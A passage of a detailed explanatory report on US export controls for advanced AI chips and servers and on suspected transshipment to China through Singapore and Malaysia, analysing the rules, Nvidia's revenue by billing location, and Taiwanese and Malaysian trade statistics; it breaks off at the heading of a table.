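# Transshipment of AI servers through Singapore, Malaysia and Southeast Asia

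## What the US controls cover and why the trade runs through Southeast Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and computers containing them, to China. The stated aim is to limit China's military use of AI and its work on the most capable AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, and the firms that build computers around them kept selling the same equipment to most other countries. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand bought a lot of it. US officials suspect that some of those machines ended up in China, and prosecutors in both Singapore and the United States have brought charges. Much of the trade was legal, however. Whether a particular sale broke the law depends on how powerful the chip is, who owns the buyer, and what happened to the machine after delivery.

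The US controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Goods subject to the EAR remain so after export and resale. A chip shipped from California under these regulations is still covered in a Singapore warehouse, even after a third or fourth owner has bought it.

### Which machines the rules cover

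An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, often eight, with connections so fast that software can use them almost as one large processor. It also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling equipment. A typical server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Data centres rarely buy these chips on their own. They buy servers by the dozen or the hundred, so a rule that covered only bare chips would miss most of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls both chips and servers. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirm that a computer containing a controlled chip falls under the same licence requirement as the chip.

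To decide which chips are powerful enough to matter, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that the bureau issued in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Since manufacturers' datasheets already give performance in operations, multiplying the datasheet figure by the bit length gives the answer directly.

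Nvidia advertises almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros, and BIS tells exporters to leave sparsity out. Without it, the chip performs about 1,980 trillion. Multiplying 1,980 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. (Starting from 16-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.)

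If the rule limited only processing power, buyers could get around it by buying more of the weaker chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,800 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a licence. For some less capable chips, the 2023 rule allowed exports to China if the exporter notified BIS and the bureau did not object within 25 days.

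The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections, and sold them there lawfully until the autumn of 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped the connection test. BIS wrote that it had learned that chips outside the first rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

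### Whom the rules treat as Chinese

The 2022 chip rule was based on destination, so exporters needed a licence to ship to China or Macau. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could generally buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore without one, unless another restriction applied to that buyer or use. By October 2023, BIS was citing credible public reports of Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used them in data centres abroad.

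In one of two changes that took effect on 17 November 2023, BIS extended the destination requirement to a longer list of countries. The list covered countries it already monitored because of national security or missile technology concerns and those under a US arms embargo, with exceptions for certain close partners. In Southeast Asia, it included Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos but not Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia.

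BIS also introduced the headquarters test, which requires an exporter to get a licence before supplying a controlled chip or server to any company, wherever it operates, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS said it was worried that Chinese firms would set up cloud and data servers in other countries and train their AI models there. From that date, BIS treated an application to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur roughly as it would one to supply the parent in Shenzhen, with a presumption of denial. A Malaysian-owned company in the same city could buy the same server without a licence.

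Two features of the test matter for nearly every case in the region. First, in its 2023 form, it applied when the exporter had "knowledge" that the item was for such a company. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a court or regulator can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A supplier who sincerely believed a convincing lie is therefore in a very different position from one who chose not to ask. Second, the test concerns companies and their parent companies, not the citizenship of individual owners. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns a Singapore company outright and runs it from there, it is far from obvious that the company has a Chinese headquarters or parent.

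For about a year it was unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026, said that the older requirement had remained in force and that exporters had needed licences for companies with Chinese headquarters all along. Part of the issue, Quartz (2026) reported, was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia had been able to acquire advanced chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, wrote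 of industry-wide confusion and possible inadvertent violations. That confusion doesn't make an unlicensed sale from those twelve months lawful, but it could well make it harder to show that the seller knew a licence was required.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and anything less advanced. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this applies only to exports that meet strict conditions, including third-party testing in the United States. Applications to send the same goods to China from another country, such as Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial.

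### Five ways for a server to move

Transshipment is an ordinary and lawful part of freight, though news reports often use the word for anything suspicious.

- Transit: the server is on an aircraft from Taipei to Frankfurt that stops in Singapore to refuel. Nobody unloads it.
- Transshipment: handlers in Singapore take the server off one aircraft and put it on another, bound for the customer in Jakarta named on the original order.
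- Re-export: a Singapore company takes delivery and later sends the server to Malaysia. Under the EAR, a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it can need a US licence even though neither country is the United States.
- In-country transfer: a data-centre company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, sells the server to another company in Johor. The EAR treats a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country as a separate event, again one that can need a licence.
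- Diversion: the supplier has a signed statement that the server is for a data centre in Johor, and it goes to Shenzhen.

Diversion can be a re-export, as in that example, or an in-country transfer in which an undeclared company takes over a server that never leaves its rack. Under the EAR, an export that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the second. A seller in California who ships a server to Singapore knowing that it will continue to China has therefore exported it to China.

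### From the factory to Johor

In a hypothetical but typical order, a factory in Taiwan makes the chips to Nvidia's design. A server manufacturer assembles them into eight-chip machines, in Taiwan or the United States, and sells the machines to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a company in Singapore, which says they are for a data centre in Johor. The invoice goes to Singapore, but the crates may pass through Singapore or fly straight to Malaysia.

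Goods assembled in Taiwan may never enter the United States, but US law can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. The 2023 version covered advanced chips and servers bound for the listed countries, or for a company anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this coverage to all destinations, and BIS kept that change when it rescinded the rest of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

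The table shows where the order would have needed a US licence before November 2026, when BIS began requiring one for most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

| What happens | US licence needed before November 2026? | Who supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company with no Chinese parent buys the server for use in Malaysia | No | The buyer, in a statement to the supplier |
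| The Singapore buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Yes, from 17 November 2023 | The buyer, plus whatever ownership records the supplier can find |
| The Singapore company sends the server on to Johor | Only if the company receiving it has a Chinese headquarters or parent | The Singapore company, in its customs papers |
| The data-centre company hands the server to another firm in Malaysia | Only if the new user has a Chinese headquarters or parent | The two firms |
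| Somebody ships the server to China | Yes, since October 2022 | The shipper |
| A customer in China uses the server over a network | No rule aimed at this; lawyers dispute the status of some past cases | The data-centre operator |

At almost every step, the key information comes from the party with the most to gain from giving a false answer. The supplier asks who the end user is, meaning the company that will run the machine, the buyer fills in a form, and a distributor passes it along. BIS has tried to strengthen this paperwork. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter must print the control classification of an advanced chip or server on the commercial invoice so that later holders know what they have, and firms anywhere in the supply chain can use a model certificate to tell each other that the US rules apply. These measures help honest resellers but don't prevent a dishonest one from reprinting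 an invoice.

The supplier has the best chance of catching a false statement, since it can refuse to ship. Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to identify a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent before shipment, and names Singapore and Malaysia among the places where checking the buyer's address is not enough. BIS also issued guidance in 2025 on spotting diversion of AI chips, which lists warning signs and recommended checks, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But a supplier that checks too closely may lose a large order to a less careful competitor.

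After delivery, the supplier can ask to visit, or compare serial numbers when a customer requests repairs. BIS can request an end-use check, in which an official visits the location listed in the paperwork to see whether the goods are there. The bureau posts export control officers to a few foreign cities, including Singapore, where they depend on the host government's cooperation. An officer can count the servers in a data hall, but finding out who ultimately owns the company that leases the hall takes separate work. Local customs officers see the declared contents and the named recipient, but they apply their own country's law, which may have no equivalent of the headquarters test. The data-centre landlord sees the machines every day but usually has no duty to report on them.

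The network row is the only one in which no goods move, since a Chinese engineer can train a model on chips in Johor without importing anything. BIS had noticed this by October 2023 and asked cloud companies for comments on possible further rules, including duties to identify their customers, but it placed no general licence requirement on renting out computing power. The new rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote use. BIS now also makes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind, which Morrison Foerster describes as contestable.

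### Why this region

Officials, lawyers and journalists give several explanations for Southeast Asia's part in the trade, and often present them together as if all were equally well supported.

The best documented explanation is the gap in US licensing. Under the regulations before November 2026, as the table shows, a buyer without Chinese ownership in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand needed no enforced licence, while a buyer in China did. A person who wanted servers for China therefore had good reason to find, or create, a buyer in a country outside the list. The gap does not explain the choice of region, because Germany, Japan and Mexico were outside the list too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that closed the gap, covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries that "present a higher-than-normal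 risk of diversion". Brazil is far from China, so its inclusion suggests that the bureau considered more than geography. The quoted phrase expresses the regulator's judgement of risk, not a count of diverted servers.

Local law is also documented, but it too helps explain why diversion through the region was possible more than why it happened there. Governments commonly enforce controls agreed by the United Nations or a group of states, and leave the United States to enforce rules it made alone. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reported the government's statement on 16 November 2026 that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws. That statement does not make circumvention an offence, and prosecutors in the best-known Singapore case relied on fraud law. A trader who breaks only a US rule may run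 little risk from the local police, but the same would be true in a great many countries.

The region stands out more for its business ties with China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the controls in 2023, it wrote that it wanted to impair diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Singapore and Malaysia fit that description. Chinese technology companies have regional offices in both, many business people in both work in Mandarin, and China is the region's largest trading partner. These ties make it easier to find a willing intermediary, but they also produce a large volume of legal sales, and a Chinese business contact is not evidence of diversion. The bureau's statement identifies a risk factor but doesn't show how much of the trade that factor explains.

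Easy company formation has weaker support as an explanation. An entrepreneur can register a company in Singapore within a day or two, with share capital of one Singapore dollar. One director must live there, but corporate-service firms will supply one for a fee. This is convenient for somebody who needs a buyer with no visible Chinese parent, though registration is about as quick in Britain or Delaware. BIS's remark about foreign subsidiaries shows that Chinese firms did buy through companies abroad, but a subsidiary with a known parent is nearly the opposite of a front company, and it was a lawful buyer until November 2023. The explanation remains a plausible guess without data on how many of the suspect buyers were newly registered shells and how that compares with buyers elsewhere.

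For AI servers, it is mostly conjecture that ports and free zones explain the route, though that is the most obvious explanation. Singapore is the world's busiest transshipment port, and both it and Malaysia have free zones where goods can wait and change carriers without incurring import duty. But those ports grew up around sea containers, and a 130-kilogram machine worth a few hundred thousand dollars usually travels by air. Being a hub may help more because freight forwarders will re-document a shipment the same afternoon, and because customs officers see so much electronic equipment that one more pallet draws no attention. This seems right, but establishing it would take shipment records.

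Malaysia's data-centre boom, strongest in Johor, also made illicit orders harder to spot. Legitimate customers there were buying AI servers in large quantities, so a request for several hundred from a little-known Malaysian company, which would have puzzled any supplier in 2019, looked routine by 2024. This legitimate demand also means that large imports do not by themselves prove diversion.

Hong Kong used to have most of these advantages in stronger form: a free port, quick company registration, a land border with mainland China, and a government that declines to enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. US export rules also treated it separately and more leniently until Washington ended that treatment during 2020. Morrison Foerster notes that China now includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes. When the chip rules arrived in 2022, a server bound for Hong Kong therefore needed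 a licence just as one bound for Shanghai did. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in Hong Kong has needed a licence even to take delivery in Malaysia.

Smugglers can still move goods through Hong Kong, but they can't begin with a lawful sale there. Until November 2026, they could do so in Singapore or Malaysia, where an American supplier could ship to a buyer with no Chinese parent without a licence and with its papers in order. Any offence would be committed later, by someone else. Whether traders shifted from Hong Kong to Southeast Asia for this reason is unproven. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the data-centre boom.

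## Nvidia's Singapore revenue: where a sale is billed and where the goods go

In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia recorded $7.7 billion of revenue, or 22% of its total, under Singapore, and only $5.4 billion under China, including Hong Kong. The Singapore figure seemed to support the suspicion that trade with China had moved to Southeast Asia. Early in 2025, US officials were asking whether goods were being diverted to China through Singapore, while Singapore's ministers told their parliament that almost none of the goods had ever been in the country. Both sides could point to accurate figures, because a sale can be billed in one country and delivered to another.

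### What Nvidia reported

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2025 ran from late January 2024 to 26 January 2025. Until autumn 2025, the company broke down its revenue by billing location, the country to which it sends the invoice. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its yearly report to the US securities regulator. The others come from its quarterly reports.

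| Period | Total revenue | Billed to Singapore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | $2.3 billion | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $6.8 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $23.7 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $7.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $10.2 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | No longer reported | |

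Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue fluctuated from quarter to quarter. Subtracting Singapore revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2025 from the full-year figure leaves $6.3 billion for the last quarter, or 16% of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter.

Nvidia warned that these figures do not show where its products were shipped. In its report for the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia (2024) wrote that most shipments behind the Singapore revenue had gone elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". In its annual report of February 2025, it explained: "Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere." It added that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of the year's revenue.

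For fiscal 2025, the sums are:

- Total revenue: $130.497 billion
- Billed to Singapore: $23.684 billion
- Shipped to Singapore: less than 2% of the total, so less than $2.610 billion
- Billed to Singapore but shipped somewhere else: at least $21.074 billion

The last figure is a minimum. Some of the goods that arrived in Singapore may have been for customers with a billing address in another country, in which case they should not be subtracted from the $23.7 billion. The remainder is therefore between $21.1 billion and $23.7 billion, and Nvidia does not name a destination for any of it.

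### How a sale comes to count as Singaporean

Suppose an American cloud company buys chips for its Asian operations through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia invoices the subsidiary, but the chips go to a factory in Taiwan, which builds them into servers for a data centre in Tokyo. Nvidia records the revenue as coming from Singapore, though the chips never entered the country.

If a trading company in Singapore buys servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan to send on to China, Nvidia's revenue from the chips counts as Taiwanese, because Nvidia sold them to the manufacturer and invoiced it in Taiwan. This is true even if the servers pass through Singapore.

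Nvidia assigns revenue to the billing location of its direct customers, mostly server makers, distributors and system integrators. It only estimates what the eventual buyers purchase, using order information and its own sales data. The Singapore figure can therefore leave out a suspicious order while counting a harmless one. Some suspicious orders may still be counted, for instance if they go through a distributor with a billing office there, but there was never much reason to expect the figure to track smuggling.

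### The suspicion of early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and people in Washington wanted to know which chips it had used. In its technical report on V3, the model the new one was built on, DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had once been allowed to sell in China. People in Washington suspected that DeepSeek also had chips that no one could lawfully have sold it, and that some of those had come through Singapore.

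Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg that Washington was looking into that route. *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, a news story reposted by the brokerage Tiger Brokers, said the Commerce Department was reportedly making the inquiries. At the end of January, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, both members of the US House committee on China, wrote to the White House national security adviser. They wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries acted against transshipment to China.

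Nvidia said there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore. Singapore's trade ministry cited this assurance in a press statement on 1 February, which Digital Policy Alert's *MTI statement on whether DeepSeek acquired US export-controlled Nvidia chips* (2025) summarises. The ministry gave a figure of its own two and a half weeks later.

On 18 February Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that, based on checks so far, physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). He said major enterprises and the Singapore government were using most of those products in the country. He understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore businesses "did not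 involve physical shipments into Singapore".

Jamus Lim, an opposition member, accepted that legitimate accounting could explain the numbers, but argued that such a lopsided headline figure would invite action from Washington anyway. The version of his question in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025) mistakenly compares about $7 billion for Singapore, roughly the amount for a single quarter, with nine-month totals for Nvidia as a whole and for China. Singapore's nine-month figure was $17.4 billion, which matches the share of around 20% that he cited and puts Singapore ahead of China rather than behind it.

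Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, replied that there was "nothing unusual or unbalanced" about a regional headquarters city booking sales for goods that go elsewhere. According to the *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Tan then explained that the 22% was based on where Nvidia's customers were billed, and that the figure of under 1% covered the same quarter. Nvidia's own ceiling of 2%, published eight days later, covered the whole fiscal year, so it is compatible with the figure of under 1%.

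### How far the minister's figure goes

If Tan's figure is right, it rules out the simplest version of the suspicion, that billions of dollars' worth of servers arrived in Singapore every quarter and then went on to China. Singapore is well placed to know this because its customs service monitors imports.

The figure is much less informative about goods delivered elsewhere. A company in Singapore can order servers for delivery straight from Taiwan to a third country, and those goods could reach China without passing through Singapore customs. Multinationals centralising their invoices would explain why 99% of the revenue involved no delivery to Singapore, but so would a Singapore front company directing shipments from abroad. Tan did not say where the goods went. His wording ("we understand") suggests that on this point he was relying on what others had told his ministry.

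For that quarter, 1% of Nvidia's revenue was about $350 million, enough to buy more than 1,100 eight-chip servers at roughly $300,000 each. V3's 2,048 chips would fill 256 servers, costing about $77 million at the same price, or 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. A purchase of that size could have gone unnoticed within the small share that did arrive in Singapore. The $7.7 billion billed to Singapore would pay for roughly a hundred times as many servers as V3 needed. National percentages are too coarse to reveal a purchase of this size, so neither the 22% nor the 1% could have settled anything about DeepSeek. Nine days after the debate, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia.

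### Does the growth need a sinister explanation?

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8% to 18% in two years, just as the US tightened its controls on China. That rise looks more suggestive of transshipment than the size of the share, which is easy to explain.

Part of the rise reflects a change in what Nvidia sells. In fiscal 2023 it still earned a large part of its revenue from gaming and other products. By fiscal 2025 data-centre equipment brought in 88% of revenue, and the companies that buy such equipment are the most likely to run central purchasing offices. The amount billed to Singapore was equal to 15% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023, 14% in fiscal 2024 and 21% in fiscal 2025. Measured this way, Singapore's share rose by about a third over the period, while its share of total revenue more than doubled. This is only a rough correction, since some of the Singapore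 revenue was for other products.

The timing also doesn't closely match a simple switch of orders from China to Singapore. The second round of US controls took effect in the quarter to January 2024, and revenue billed to China roughly halved, from $4.0 billion to $1.9 billion. A switch should have raised revenue billed to Singapore, but it fell from $2.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It rose quickly afterwards, and new intermediaries take time to set up, so I wouldn't put much weight on one quarter.

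Nvidia (2025) gave more direct evidence in its report for the quarter to July 2025. It wrote that over 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers, both in that quarter and in the half-year. "Controlled" here means above the main US thresholds. Singapore billings for the half-year totalled $19.2 billion, so customers based outside the US accounted for at most $192 million of controlled equipment.

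That figure supports the invoicing explanation well, but it covers only February to July 2025, after the suspicion had become public, and Nvidia gave no equivalent figure for 2023 or 2024 in its annual report. It is also based on who placed the order, so a US-based server maker counts as a US-based customer even if it sells the finished machine to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur.

### The change to headquarters

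The July 2025 report was the last with a line for Singapore. In the next one, for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) began reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. It said that billing location often reflected a centralised invoicing address, and that headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Nvidia recalculated earlier periods on the new basis. Its *Segment Information* (2026), from the following annual report, includes fiscal 2025, so that year's $130.5 billion in revenue can be compared on both bases.

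| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | No separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Any customer headquartered in Singapore must be included in the $4.4 billion for "other". So at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore came from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. Most of the Singapore revenue therefore came from foreign companies using a Singapore address, as Nvidia and the ministers had claimed.

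But the China line rose too, by $7.9 billion. Nvidia must therefore have billed companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong for at least that much through offices in other places. The tables don't show how much of it went through Singapore, though Singapore is an obvious candidate. The amount doesn't imply a breach of US rules, because Nvidia was selling Chinese companies products below the thresholds that year, and a Chinese computer maker might buy graphics chips for laptops it sells in Europe. But the comparison undermines any suggestion that the fiscal 2025 billings had nothing to do with Chinese customers.

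By the summer of 2026, Nvidia's geographic breakdown of revenue was less detailed and had no separate line for any Southeast Asian country. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $60.1 billion from customers headquartered in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan, $7.9 billion from China and $1.3 billion from everywhere else. Nvidia assigns revenue by where its direct customer is headquartered, so chips that a Malaysian data centre buys through a Taiwanese server maker count towards Taiwan's total.

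For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be as much as $10 billion and would include Southeast Asian buyers. The geographic table for July 2026 has no such estimate.

### Records that would answer the question

Nvidia could settle the invoicing question by publishing the delivery country for each order billed to Singapore. Its statements about shipments imply that it has this information. The list would show where the goods behind the unexplained $21 billion were delivered. If nearly all of them went to Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, the billing figure itself would give little reason for suspicion.

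A delivery address, however, shows only where a server went first. To find diversion, an investigator needs the server makers' records of each machine's serial number, declared end user and delivery address. Someone then has to match those records to actual machines through inspections or repair requests. This work is slow and produces evidence about particular buyers, not about a country's share of revenue.

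Companies and governments keep most of these records private. Customs statistics are the nearest public substitute, because they count goods that cross a border, regardless of who was billed.

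## The rise in AI server imports to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam

Taiwan assembles a large share of the world's AI servers, and its customs office records where each shipment goes. In April 2025 it recorded $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI work) going to Malaysia, more than half the total for all of 2024. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported the figure, which an X user had compiled from Taiwan's official data, along with fears that the chips were moving on to China. Comparing the imports with Malaysia's data-centre construction shows roughly how much of them that construction could account for.

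### What the tariff codes count

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list whose six-digit codes are the same in every country. The HS has no code for AI servers. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues add up trade under three codes that cover most of the hardware.

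| Code | AI hardware it covers | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50, processing units | Complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80, other computer units | Nvidia's HGX baseboards, which carry the AI chips and their connections | Adapters, docking stations and other add-on units |
| 8473.30, parts and accessories | Graphics cards | Motherboards, memory modules, computer cases |

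Many published figures are even less detailed. According to TrendForce, Taiwan's trade office gives values only for whole tariff headings, and heading 8471 includes both budget laptops and Nvidia DGX servers.

Even the three narrower codes cover both controlled and uncontrolled goods. China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion of goods under them in March 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). US rules barred sales of the most powerful chips to both at the time, so most of these imports were presumably ordinary equipment and the weaker AI chips that Nvidia could still sell there.

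Countries also disagree about which code to use. For July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under the same code. Nobody suspects smuggling on that route, and the totals for the three codes combined are close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, so the two countries mostly recorded the same goods under different codes.

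### What Taiwan shipped to Malaysia

Two sets of figures for Malaysia circulate widely, and both start in 2023. One is the X user's "GPU" series. The other, from TrendForce and the technology site Tom's Hardware, covers "computer systems" (heading 8471).

| Period | "GPUs" | "Computer systems" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About $56 million (implied by the growth rate) | $3.4 million |
| March 2024 | | $402 million or $161 million |
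| All of 2024 | $4.88 billion | |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion | |
| February 2025 | $0.63 billion | |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | $1.87 billion or $2.40 billion |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | |

The last column shows alternatives because the two outlets disagree. Tom's Hardware gives $402 million and $1.87 billion for the two later Marches, while TrendForce gives $161 million and $2.40 billion. The "GPU" series can't be a subset of the computer series in either version, because Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports 3,400% growth since March 2023, which implies a starting value many times larger than the one for all computers. The GPU series can't consist of parts under heading 8473 either, since Taiwan shipped only $61 million of those to Malaysia in March 2025. The compilers probably used different codes for similar boards and machines, so adding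 the series together would be a mistake.

They do agree on the scale of the change, from at most tens of millions of dollars a month in early 2023 to around $2 billion in March 2025. The worldwide growth in imports doesn't explain a jump that size. Global imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes averaged a third more per month in the first four months of 2025 than in 2024, while Malaysia's "GPU" imports quadrupled.

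Tom's Hardware dates the start of the rise to December 2023, just after the second round of US controls took effect. The timing is consistent with diversion, but also with a data-centre industry that was just starting to order in bulk. Buyers also had a reason to hurry in early 2025. From 15 May, the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips Malaysia could import, and nobody knew until that month that Washington would drop it. Some of April's record imports may therefore be orders brought forward.

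The record is much less detailed after that. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam each set a first-half record in 2025, partly because of servers, graphics cards and chips. Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026) data show that Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan were only RM1.1 billion (roughly $270 million) higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. Monthly server imports from Taiwan must therefore have been well below April's peak by then, unless imports of other Taiwanese goods had collapsed.

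Malaysia's imports surged again in July 2026, when they were 36.4% higher than a year earlier. In 2025 they had grown by 6.0%, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia's trade recorded its highest performance in 2025, exceeding RM3 trillion* (2026). The trade totals in the department's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* put July 2026 imports at about RM171 billion. AI servers may well be a large part of the increase, but these figures cover all imports.

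### The data-centre boom

Singapore was the region's main data-centre hub until 2019, when the government stopped approving new sites because of the land and electricity they used. It lifted the pause in 2022 but rationed new capacity, which the industry measures by the electrical power a data centre can supply to the equipment inside. The first round of awards, in 2023, came to about 80 megawatts (MW), and a plan published in 2024 offered at least 300 MW more. Developers who wanted hundreds of megawatts near Singapore went across the strait to Johor.

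Johor has since gone from negligible capacity to one of the world's largest emerging clusters of AI infrastructure, according to Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia as a whole had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in November 2026, and that industry sources think about half of it serves Chinese customers. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, names Microsoft and Google as the main sources of upcoming capacity and describes campuses of several hundred megawatts each.

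Approved investment in Malaysian data centres grew even faster, from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4% of all investment approved that year, to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9%. Some of the approved projects may never be built; by November, banks had put about half of their pending data-centre loans on hold.

It's hard to convert the RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) into planned megawatts without knowing whether it includes servers. A common rule of thumb is $10 million per megawatt for the building and its power and cooling equipment, so if the sum covers only those, it pays for 2,400 MW. Servers add roughly $21 million per megawatt on the assumptions used below, and if they are included, it pays for fewer than 800 MW. Whether they are included depends on the business model. Chai points out that in colocation centres, a fast-growing part of the market, the operator owns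 the building and tenants bring their own servers. Those servers appear in customs data but not necessarily in the operator's investment plan. Such differences may also explain why Chai puts total investment at more than $34 billion while CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) gives nearly $100 billion since 2021.

### From dollars to megawatts

The best period for a comparison is January 2024 to April 2025, the sixteen months that the "GPU" series covers in full. Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia in that period totaled $11.33 billion ($4.88 billion plus $6.45 billion). Converting that value to electrical power requires three assumptions.

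1. All of the $11.33 billion was AI hardware. This is generous, given how much else the codes can include.
2. The hardware cost $30,000 per chip, with a share of the server included. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, lists both values and chip counts for several smuggling cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At manufacturers' prices, which leave out the smugglers' mark-up, dividing one by the other gives $25,000 to $37,500.
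3. Each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, and the network and storage equipment around it needs a little more. For the newer B200, 2 kilowatts is a fairer figure.

At $30,000 per chip, $11.33 billion would buy about 378,000 chips, which would need about 530 MW at 1.4 kilowatts each. The next table shows how this estimate changes under different assumptions.

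| Assumptions | Chips | Power needed |
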